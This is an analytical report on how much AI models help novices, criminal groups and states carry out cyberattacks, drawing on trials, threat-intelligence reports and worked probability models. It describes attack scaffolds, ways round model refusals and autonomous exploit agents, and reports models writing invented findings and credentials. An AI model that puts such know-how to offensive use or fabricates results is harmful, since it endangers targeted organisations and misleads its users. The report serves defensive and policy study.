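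With Incalmo, the model chooses the next goal and conventional programs containing expert knowledge carry it out. When the researchers had the models choose from 19 smaller steps instead of these high-level goals, all ten models they tested failed in all ten networks. Small models with Incalmo succeeded in 9 of those networks, while larger models without it succeeded in 2. On this task, expertise written into software helped more than a larger model did. However, the simulated networks had no defenders, and newer models may need less of this help.

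Attackers can reuse scaffolds that experts have built and published. The code for Incalmo and nano-analyzer is public, so novices, criminals and states can all download it. They still have to get a scaffold working on their target, and Mozilla's engineers had to make a lot of adjustments to do that. They also have to choose an effective scaffold. Forescout saw the administrator of a criminal forum discussing PentestGPT, a free scaffold that Singer and colleagues had found ineffective on their networks.

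### Source code, working copies and automatic checks

Attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can, and they can run their own copy of the program. They usually can't do either with software that a bank writes for itself. Not having the source code matters because, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports, the security-testing company XBOW found that Mythos Preview's improvement over earlier models was especially large when it had source code.

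Commercial products fall in between. A criminal group can buy a copy, but the copy is compiled, and studying a compiled program takes more skill than reading source code. A state has specialists for that work and might also steal the source code. To get a working copy of the software in a hospital device or a factory controller, an attacker has to buy the equipment.

Forescout's search for bugs in OpenNDS, free software that runs the login pages of Wi-Fi networks, shows how much it helps to have a working copy of the program. A public scaffold called RAPTOR produced 72 alerts and rejected 66 of them. Another AI agent tested the remaining six against a running copy of OpenNDS and rejected four, leaving two real bugs that were previously unknown. Any attacker who can install OpenNDS could do the same. AddressSanitizer, the crash detector used in many of the published finds, is also free, but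 it normally requires the program's source code, so attackers mostly can't use it on software whose source code is private.

### Expert triage

Automatic checks leave some findings for people to sort, and how many depends mainly on false alarms. After Fort published his first test, a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD bug even after the code had been repaired. AISLE then ran seven models on the repaired function, and they wrongly reported a bug in 13 of 19 runs.

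Let *p* be the share of functions that contain a serious bug, *s* the chance that the model flags a faulty function, and *f* the chance that it flags a sound one. The share of flagged functions that are really faulty is:

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious bug and the model never misses it (*s* = 1). If the model wrongly flags 1% of the other functions (*f* = 1%), the searcher gets about ten false alarms for each real bug. If *f* is 68%, as in AISLE's test, the searcher gets about 680. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function that still looks suspicious, but serious bugs are so rare that even a small *f* creates a lot of work.

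Scaffolds can do some of this sorting. The smallest model in AISLE's test, GPT-OSS-20b, wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three of its runs, but in none of three runs inside the nano-analyzer scaffold. AISLE still had to examine the best candidates from the kernel scan separately.

Forescout has tried to find out how useful models would be to an attacker without much expertise. In Forescout's 2025 tests of more than 50 models, 55% failed the harder of two bug-finding exercises and 93% failed the harder of two exploit exercises. Even the successful exploits needed substantial guidance from the researchers. In 2026 Forescout gave eight newer models the ability to run commands, and wrote prompts that imitated an inexperienced attacker. All eight passed both bug-finding exercises. Four wrote the simpler exploit, and two of those, Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also wrote the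 harder one. (OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit exercises.)

Forescout concludes that the best models put finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within reach of inexperienced attackers. But its four exercises used small pieces of code with known answers, and its test on real software was less encouraging for a novice. Forescout gave each model five attempts to find a serious flaw in an old version of OpenNDS. Of the 40 runs, 5 found a real flaw and 28 ended in false alarms. Kimi K2.5 passed all four exercises but raised false alarms in all five of its OpenNDS runs. Forescout's researchers could recognise the false alarms because they had already analysed the program by hand.

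Criminal groups vary more in expertise than novices do. Some have members who can test an exploit, and Forescout found experienced criminals coaching newcomers in using AI, so some beginners may be able to get expert help. State services that already find their own vulnerabilities must be able to do triage.

### Money and maintainers

AISLE's kernel scans and model comparisons cost less than $100 in total model use. Vidoc's more thorough method cost up to $30 per file. At that price, scanning the FreeBSD kernel's 35,000 files would cost about $1 million. A novice could afford AISLE's search, a rich criminal group might pay for Vidoc's if it expected enough profit, and a state could pay for many such searches. Defenders also get subsidies. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in support over six months to water utilities, community banks and other organisations, including credits for its models,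 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*.

Unlike attackers, defenders can ask the maintainers, who know the code best, whether a reported vulnerability is real. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that after a Mythos scan of the data-transfer program curl reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. But an attacker with a working copy of the program can test an exploit, and if it works, doesn't need the maintainers' opinion.

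| Defenders' advantage | Novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted models, fewer refusals | No; public and open-weight models only | Partly; Forescout saw stolen subscriptions on sale, though not to vetted tiers | Probably, by theft, recruitment or its own models |
| Scaffold | Can download one, but may not get it working | Yes, with some technical staff | Yes, and can build its own |
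| Source code and a working copy | Open-source software only | Also copies of commercial products, usually without the source | Often, including source code it can steal |
| Automatic checks | Partly; the tools are free but need setting up | Yes, for software it can run | Yes |
| Expert triage | No, unless a model or an expert does it | Some groups | Yes |
| Money for repeated searches | Tens or hundreds of dollars | Enough for a targeted search | Yes |
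| Maintainers' confirmation | No | No | No, but can test exploits itself |

The entries for states, and most of those for criminal groups, are inferences from skills and budgets rather than test results.

### What attackers can skip

An attacker needs only one usable bug, while a defender would like to fix them all. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable bugs and a defender has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The attacker still has to find a surviving bug.

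Attackers also skip much of the work that slows defenders down. They don't have to write a patch, report the bug, negotiate a disclosure date or rate the severity of many other findings. Most of them can also choose their target. A criminal who wants money can look for any firm that has left an n-day unpatched, whereas a defender has to protect the systems it owns. A state that wants a particular ministry's files has less choice.

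Defenders reply that an attacker needs every step of an attack to work, so blocking one step stops it. If an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works only 33% of the time (0.8^5). Fort compares vulnerabilities to loose bricks in a castle wall, where a defender who cements one in takes it away from every attacker without having to know anyone's plan.

That calculation assumes one try per step. If the attacker can try each step three times, and the tries are independent, the chance of completing the chain rises to 96%. If each failed try also carries a 50% risk that the defender notices and ends the attack, the chance falls to 55%. The chain argument is therefore strongest where a defender is watching for failed attempts. Incalmo's networks have no such defender, and neither do most public tests of AI attacks.

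The strongest models have also become better at connecting the steps of an attack. Cloudflare found that earlier models would identify an interesting bug and stop, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos reached the most severe level of exploit on 16 to 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on only one or two. AISLE claims to match Mythos at finding vulnerabilities but not at writing exploits. Attackers need the exploit, and the small-model tests haven't reproduced Mythos's ability to write one.

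### How long the advantages last

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that restricted abilities reach models anyone can download after 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. The 7-month figure is less certain because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

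GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at about $46 per attempt at the simulated attack, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. Refusals barely hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models.

Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI warns against that extrapolation, because the jumps to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest it had ever measured. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. AISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model so far but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. Kimi K3 also failed at ExploitBench's hardest levels. Moonshot had planned to release K3's weights at the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared, so these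 results don't refute the estimated lag. But even a short lag can leave a large gap in ability when the best models are improving quickly.

Restricted access to a model is therefore a temporary advantage, although laboratories can renew it with each new model. A scaffold stops being an advantage when somebody publishes an equally good one, and falling prices make repeated searches affordable to more people. Private source code, test systems and maintainers' knowledge don't spread in this way, because they stay within particular organisations unless someone steals them or leaves with them. Scaffolds already do some of the expert triage by discarding many false alarms, but their output still needs checking, as AISLE's kernel scan showed. Novices will probably get strong models and ready-made scaffolds before they get a reliable way to tell which findings are real.

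## How much does AI help people with little hacking skill?

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps people is to give it to some, withhold it from others and compare how far they get. AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American non-profit research institute, and it showed little clear benefit. A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to a newer AI system that worked almost alone, and it solved all of them. Any estimate of how much AI now helps novices depends largely on how one reconciles these two results.

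### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half, the control group, had no AI. Those with AI used the models as chatbots, so they got advice and code but had to carry out the attack themselves.

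The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three complete attack chains of varying difficulty. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, so differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

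That doesn't make the effects zero. Splitting 157 people by skill and then by access to AI leaves few people in each comparison. Suppose each group contained 39 novices, and 20% finished the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it. (The 18-point gap is RAND's, and the other numbers are assumptions.) The standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.20 × 0.80/39 + 0.38 × 0.62/39) ≈ 0.10

The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −2 to 38 percentage points, so AI might have done nothing for these novices or nearly tripled their success rate. RAND would have needed about 96 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point effect.

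The difference between AI's effect on novices and its effect on technical participants is even less certain. It is 13 points, but with groups of this size the margin of error is nearly 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps weaker performers most.

The harder chains are better evidence of low uplift, because almost nobody finished them. If none of 39 people with AI could finish a task, the true success rate for people like them would be unlikely to exceed 7%. "Almost nobody" supports a slightly weaker conclusion, but it still rules out that a chatbot from August 2025 let most novices carry out a difficult attack.

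Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished also undoes some of the randomisation. If AI helped some slow novices finish instead of giving up, their long times would make the AI group look slower, and the speed-up for any given novice would be larger than 2.2 times.

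Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much models help with their safeguards in place, and people using open-weight models may meet fewer refusals.

### Help at the start of an attack

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would have improved performance at every stage. They think AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both.

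AI can help a novice a lot with the first step of an attack but only slightly raise their chance of completing it. As an invented example, suppose an attack has four steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each. The novice completes the whole attack about 6% of the time (0.5^4). If AI raises the chance of success to 90% on the first step only, the completion rate rises to 11%. If AI raises it to 90% on all four steps, the completion rate rises to 66%. A trial that counts only finished attacks could easily miss the 40-point improvement in the first step.

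In capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests, solving a challenge reveals a hidden piece of text, the flag. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes an occasional player who met an unfamiliar obstacle at a contest called Break The Syntax. An AI assistant identified the type of obstacle and pointed towards a way round it. The player didn't get the flag from that exchange, but would probably have given up without it.

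Persistence also matters outside contests, and Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who use AI to keep going for longer. But if AI helps partly by motivating people, the trial may be a poor guide to how much it helps criminals, who already have a reason to persist.

### Do the least skilled gain most?

Counting steps instead of finished attacks gives a clearer result. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied "script kiddies", opportunistic attackers with little skill of their own. They built eight tasks that such a person might try, divided each into steps and had experts check that the steps were feasible. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by AI models and some with only the internet.

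Novices with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, and two of the three that wrote the most usable code, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also in RAND's trial. The two studies needn't conflict, because Che and colleagues count an advance from step two to step three as progress, while a study that measured only completed chains would count that attempt as a failure.

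The evidence is still thin. Che and colleagues calculated, task by task, how often a person with AI-written code would do better than a person without it. The combined estimate was 59% (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% means no difference. The internet-only baseline also tends to overstate uplift.

Che and colleagues found the largest gains among weaker performers. People below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean. Someone who ranked low partly because of a bad day will probably do better next time, with or without AI.

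*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger design for comparing skill levels. The study tested people on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. Attackers have to do this with most commercial software. According to EURECOM, a French research institute that took part, the 48 participants were 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. Each person analysed two CTF-style programs, one with an AI assistant and the other without, so the researchers could compare each person's two results.

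The measure was comprehension rate, the participant's score for understanding the program divided by the time taken. AI improved the novices' rate by about 98%, which brought it level with the experts' rate. The experts' overall rate did not improve significantly. With AI, they recognised standard algorithms two to three times faster but often spent the saved time on the unusual parts of the program.

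The same assistant was much worse at finding vulnerabilities. In about 20% of sessions, participants followed false leads from the AI, such as memory bugs that didn't exist, which made them take up to twice as long. EURECOM reports that the vulnerability-finding feature was the only AI feature whose use was associated with poorer understanding. Experts were among the people it misled most. A novice attacker can therefore read a program twice as fast with the AI, but may then lose time looking for bugs that don't exist.

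Results from a large hacking contest suggest, by contrast, that skilled teams gain the most from AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. An AI agent is a model that can take a series of actions, such as running commands and reading the results, without waiting for a person at each step. Of the teams that tried at least one challenge, about 73% of those with agents solved one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. But according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less-skilled teams did worse.

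Teams in the contest, called NeuroGrid, registered as either human-only or AI-agent teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Because they weren't assigned at random, the people who chose to bring agents may have differed from the rest in many ways. The contest also gave experts more room to gain than the reverse-engineering study did. It set 36 challenges over 72 hours, so an expert who already knows how to solve most of them can use agents to get through many more, whereas each participant in the study had only two programs to understand. AI can therefore bring novices closer to experts on one task while widening the gap in how much each can do in three days.

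### The retest without novices

RAND's own follow-up made the trial's practical conclusion out of date within a month of its publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published in June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reran the trial's challenges with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs on the user's computer. They used two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

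The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model use cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only to work around processes that had stopped responding. Participants in the trial had eight hours, and almost all of them failed the harder challenges even with a chatbot.

The trial is still good evidence of what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, but it is no longer evidence that AI can't take a novice through attacks like these. Its control group also shows that the harder challenges were hard for people without AI, which a test of the agent alone could not have shown.

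Sperisen and colleagues used newer models in the retest, though, and also replaced a chatbot with an agent, so some of the improvement may have been available in 2025. The Incalmo scaffold had already made Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, far better at breaking into networks, so a trial that gave novices a good agent in September 2025 might have found much more uplift than RAND's did.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Their evidence makes this plausible, but it doesn't measure how much AI adds to what novices can already do. RAND's researchers operated the agent, and no novice tried to install it, give it a goal or deal with a stalled process. The study had no new control group. Nobody was watching for the attack or trying to stop it. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and call for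 tests with active defenders, who may have AI of their own.

In at least one run, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so it had an easier start than the human participants did. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems that a company has only partly cleaned up after an attack.

The challenges were also far easier than attacking well-defended software. Opus 4.6 solved all of them, yet Carlini and colleagues report that its success rate at developing exploits on its own was near zero in Anthropic's internal tests. In the Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181. RAND's retest therefore supports a claim about novices attacking poorly maintained systems in spring 2026, but it provides little evidence about whether novices could attack up-to-date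 browsers.

### Agents and humans on the same programs

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to the reverse-engineering study, much like RAND's sequel. It tested nine models, working as agents, on the same two programs. As in the human study, each model could inspect the compiled program with a professional analysis tool but couldn't run it. The researchers ran every model five times on each program and awarded up to seven points for understanding it.

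| Who analysed the program | Average score, "RPC" program | Average score, "Secrets" program |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 of 48 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open-weight) | 0.2 | 2.0 |

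Doria and colleagues ranked the people by points per unit of time, separately for each program. They then tested whether they could rule out that a model scored more than one point below the top ten. They could rule this out on both programs for GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

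If someone from the bottom ten had simply run GPT-5.5 Pro on the RPC program and handed in its report, their score would have risen from about 1.7 to 6.8. With GPT-OSS 120B, it would have fallen to about 0.2, and they might not have noticed. Across all the models, 17 runs scored zero. In about 12 of these, all from open-weight models, the model made at most two useful attempts to inspect the program and then wrote a complete report with invented claims.

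How much AI helps a novice can thus depend on whether they choose the right model and recognise an invented report, and on how someone else has prepared the input. Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on the RPC program when it had to search for the relevant code itself. When the researchers converted all of the code into a more readable form and put it directly into the prompt, the model scored 6.8 with one conversion tool and 7.0 with another. It didn't show a comparable improvement on Secrets. Both programs were also compact, and the same approach can fail on real software if the program exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once.

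### What is left for the user to do

A novice using a chatbot still has to carry out the attack. The chatbot suggests a command, and the novice has to type it in the right place, understand the error message and decide what to report back. The novice can make a mistake or give up at each exchange. An agent runs the command, reads the error and tries something else, so the novice needs only enough skill to start the tool and judge its output.

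A rough formula for the novice's chance of success is:

P(success) ≈ P(starts the agent) × P(agent does the task) × P(recognises and uses the result)

Each probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded. RAND's retest suggests that the middle probability is close to 1 for its challenges, but neither RAND study measured the other two for agents. If, to use invented numbers, half of novices could get the agent working and 80% of those could recognise and use what it produced, about 40% would succeed. The baseline for the harder challenges is near zero, so the uplift would be close to 40 percentage points, far more than the trial found for chatbots.

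The number of people with little hacking skill who can use AI to hack is probably rising. Sperisen and colleagues point out that some non-technical people may find installing and running Claude Code daunting, but that chatbots can help them. Users also need a way to pay and a model that won't refuse their requests, although using an open-weight model avoids most refusals.

How easily a novice can judge an agent's output depends on the attack. In a CTF challenge it is trivial, because the agent either produces the flag or doesn't. Breaking into an unpatched server can be almost as clear, since the attacker can see whether the stolen files have arrived. A search for new vulnerabilities is harder to judge, because the novice still has to triage the agent's findings. This suggests that agents will help novices more with exploiting known vulnerabilities (n-days) on systems they can reach than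 with finding unknown ones (zero-days), unless the agents can reliably test their own findings.

Mythos Preview appears able, in some cases, to write a working exploit for people with little hacking skill. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with "no formal security training" asked the model to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. They left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Users can see an exploit work, so they have little left to do to sort real flaws from false alarms.

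This anecdote comes from the company that sells the model. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried, how many overnight runs produced nothing or what the engineers would have managed with other tools. An Anthropic engineer is also an unusual novice, because a professional programmer can set up an isolated test machine and read a crash report, and colleagues had already built a scaffold for this purpose. Still, if the anecdote is true, at least one person without formal security training got a working exploit from a single overnight run, which is enough to refute the claim that only security experts can use such a model to produce exploits.

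The closest thing to a study of a real beginner using an agent is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026). It followed one computer science student for almost a year as she tried hacking challenges with an open-source agent framework, and compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried challenges from an Austrian national contest. She had never hacked before, but she had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems, and she was one of the paper's two authors. The paper concluded that the overview, structure and guidance the agent gave her made it easier to start, but that using it raised problems of trust and dependence. Because the study had one participant and no control group, it can suggest how an agent helps a beginner, but not how often it does.

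A proper trial would randomly assign novices either to a current agent or to web search and ordinary hacking tools, and leave them to install everything themselves. Some targets would have defenders watching, and some tasks would produce false findings that the participants had to reject. A small trial would be enough to detect the benefit if agents help novices as much as the retest suggests. If the true success rates were 2% without an agent and 40% with one, about 20 people in each group would give a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND's trial had nearly four times as many people in each half.

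## How much does AI help states and other skilled attackers?

States have most of the advantages that helped defenders find the published bugs, so those finds are a better guide to what AI could do for a state than for a novice. Strong states may still have the least to gain, because they were finding zero-days and breaking into well-defended networks long before these models existed.

These arguments concern different terms of the uplift formula. A state's resources raise its chance of success with AI, and its existing skill raises its chance without AI. If both chances are high, AI will rarely let a leading state do something it couldn't do before, but it will let the state run more operations, faster, and against a wider range of targets.

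An increase in the number of targets a state can attack may matter more to the victims than to the state. A state team with time for ten targets a year picks the ten most valuable. If AI doubles the team's capacity, the next ten are worth less to the state, but they include organisations that had been safe only because nobody had time to attack them.

### What states could do already

The best public baseline comes from Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They could link some of these to a type of attacker:

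| Attacker | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| North Korean state groups | Not given | 5 | 0 |
| Criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

For the first time, more zero-days were attributed to commercial surveillance vendors, which develop and sell spyware, than to state espionage groups. A government without its own bug hunters can therefore buy access to zero-days. AI's help to such a government should be compared with what it could already buy, and the gain may mostly be a lower price or independence from the seller.

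State groups mostly targeted different software from the programs in which AI is publicly reported to have found bugs. Just over half of the zero-day use that Charrier and colleagues attributed to state espionage groups involved security appliances and edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls between an organisation's network and the internet. Most of these devices can't run the software that detects intrusions on ordinary computers, so an attacker can stay on them for a long time. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of all the zero-days.

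The 271 bugs in Firefox are weak evidence about the commercial appliances that states prefer to target, because Firefox is open source and most appliance makers keep their code private. AI could still help attackers with appliances. The best models in Doria and colleagues' study understood two small compiled programs about as well as the top human participants. Many appliance flaws, such as a failure to check input or permissions, are also easier to exploit than memory bugs.

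A state that lacks a product's source code can also steal it. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which China-linked spies took intellectual property, potentially including source code, from technology companies. They warn that attackers could use stolen code to find new bugs.

China-linked groups were already getting faster, too. Charrier and colleagues found that more of these groups were exploiting bugs soon after disclosure, and thought the groups had become better at developing and sharing exploits. They don't attribute this to AI. A China-linked group that attacks sooner in 2026 than in 2023 may just be continuing the trend.

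### How states have used AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) has the most detailed public account of states using AI to look for vulnerabilities. According to the report, groups linked to China and North Korea are particularly interested in this use. One group, UNC2814, used Google's Gemini models to study the software in TP-Link routers and programs that implement an industrial file-transfer protocol. Other attackers experimented with a plug-in for Anthropic's coding agent that draws on more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities collected by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016. The plug-in is meant to make the model examine code more like an experienced auditor.

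North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check whether published exploits worked. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, this gave APT45 a larger set of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. Google doesn't quantify this uplift, and the bugs were already known, so the case suggests that AI gave APT45 more exploits rather than a new kind of attack.

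Google also found a suspected Chinese group using two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework recorded information about the target and used it to choose its next tool, and the other found and tested vulnerabilities. Google doesn't report whether the attacks succeeded.

By September, two China-linked espionage groups were trying to build automated systems for breaking into networks, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). One group never got beyond the attempt, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets it was using. At that time, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets.

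That changed within about two months. Google's November report, covered in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes a system that compared web applications before and after a patch, wrote an exploit for the flaw and launched it without human involvement. Its operator left comments in Russian and seemed interested in French websites, but that doesn't establish whether a state was behind it. Suspected Chinese espionage groups were experimenting with agent frameworks that anyone can download, and one was building its own, probably for spying.

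Most of this evidence shows that skilled attackers have adopted AI and think it is worth their time, and perhaps that they expect it to be worth more soon. It doesn't show how many intrusions they could not have carried out without it. The use of public frameworks also weakens the idea that states are far ahead of everyone else, although a state might use public tools because they are harder to trace to it.

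### The GTG-1002 case

In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group got into a few of its targets.

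Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers objected that Anthropic hadn't published technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would let other companies look for the same attackers. Outsiders could therefore do little to check the attribution to China or the 80–90% figure. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people believe that its models are powerful and that it can catch those who misuse them.

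Even Anthropic's account of the case gives little evidence that AI gave the group new abilities. The group relied mainly on open-source hacking tools rather than its own malware. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators still had to check its output.

Google's 2026 reports make the central claim more credible because they independently describe suspected Chinese groups using agents against real organisations. They don't corroborate the figure of 80–90% of "tactical work", which also depends on what counts as a unit of work. If an agent tries 900 useless commands while a person makes 100 good ones, the agent has done 90% of the work when all commands are counted, but none when only useful commands are counted.

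### The NCSC's view of different attackers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can draw on classified intelligence, which makes its judgements valuable but hard to check. In a January 2024 assessment, it put organised criminal groups in the same tier as capable states and companies that sell to states, below the most capable states and above less-skilled hackers for hire. It published further judgements in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, and in its annual review and a companion assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in November 2026.

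| Attacker | May 2025, looking to 2027 | November 2026 review, looking to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| States | Only highly capable states can use AI's full potential in advanced operations | China is best placed to use AI against British infrastructure; Russian attackers adapt open models |
| Skilled criminals | Will probably offer AI hacking tools as a service | A ransomware attack using AI-powered malware will probably hit British infrastructure |
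| Novices | Gain "from a low base", mainly in opportunistic attacks | In a pessimistic scenario, they get powerful tools as well |

In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC called it "highly likely" that AI would improve zero-day discovery and exploitation for skilled attackers who can adapt models or build their own. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means roughly 80–90% probable. But the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. The autonomous system that Google found in November 2026 doesn't clearly refute that forecast, because it attacked popular web applications through newly patched flaws, which is less demanding than an advanced operation against a hardened target.

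States differ in how they get their models. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian attackers have been retraining open models for their intelligence needs instead of developing their own. If that is their main source, the gap between open-weight and restricted models affects Russia as well as novices, although Russia's experts can do more with the same model. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne singles out China as having both the intent and the position to use AI.

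The NCSC's latest judgements mostly concern speed and scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. The pessimistic scenario for novices, which the Ukrainian outlet Новини.LIVE describes in *Британська розвідка назвала Росію та Китай головними кіберзагрозами*, would narrow the gap between novices and states. That scenario is not a forecast, and the annual review still treats the people running operations as important.

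### How much faster is an operation?

Faster bug-finding speeds up an operation only to the extent that bug-finding was holding it up. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole operation becomes

S = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Consider an invented state operation that takes 100 days. Finding a vulnerability takes 40 days, writing an exploit takes 20, and the remaining 40 go on choosing the target, getting in, moving through the network and reading what the team steals. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the operation takes 64 days and the speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56. Even instant discovery would give only 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

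If exploit writing also becomes ten times faster, the operation takes 46 days, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. This is one reason the exploit-writing results for Mythos Preview matter more for states than a few hundred more bug findings would.

Faster discovery and exploit writing help a team less when it uses one exploit against many targets. Without AI, a team attacking ten organisations with the same zero-day might need 60 days of work to find the bug and write the exploit, then 400 days to carry out the intrusions, or 460 in total. Making the first stage ten times faster cuts the total to 406 days, so the team gets only 1.13 times as much done. China-linked groups that share exploits already spread the work of discovery over many intrusions, so they have less to gain from speeding it up.

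Agents that run the intrusions would help this team far more. Suppose the agents cut the staff's work on each intrusion from 40 days to 8, in line with the lower end of Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002. The ten intrusions then take 80 days of staff time, and the whole campaign takes 86 days instead of 460, less than a fifth as much. Staff could also supervise several intrusions at once. Models may also help staff read the stolen data at the end, since China-linked groups already use them to analyse such data, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*.

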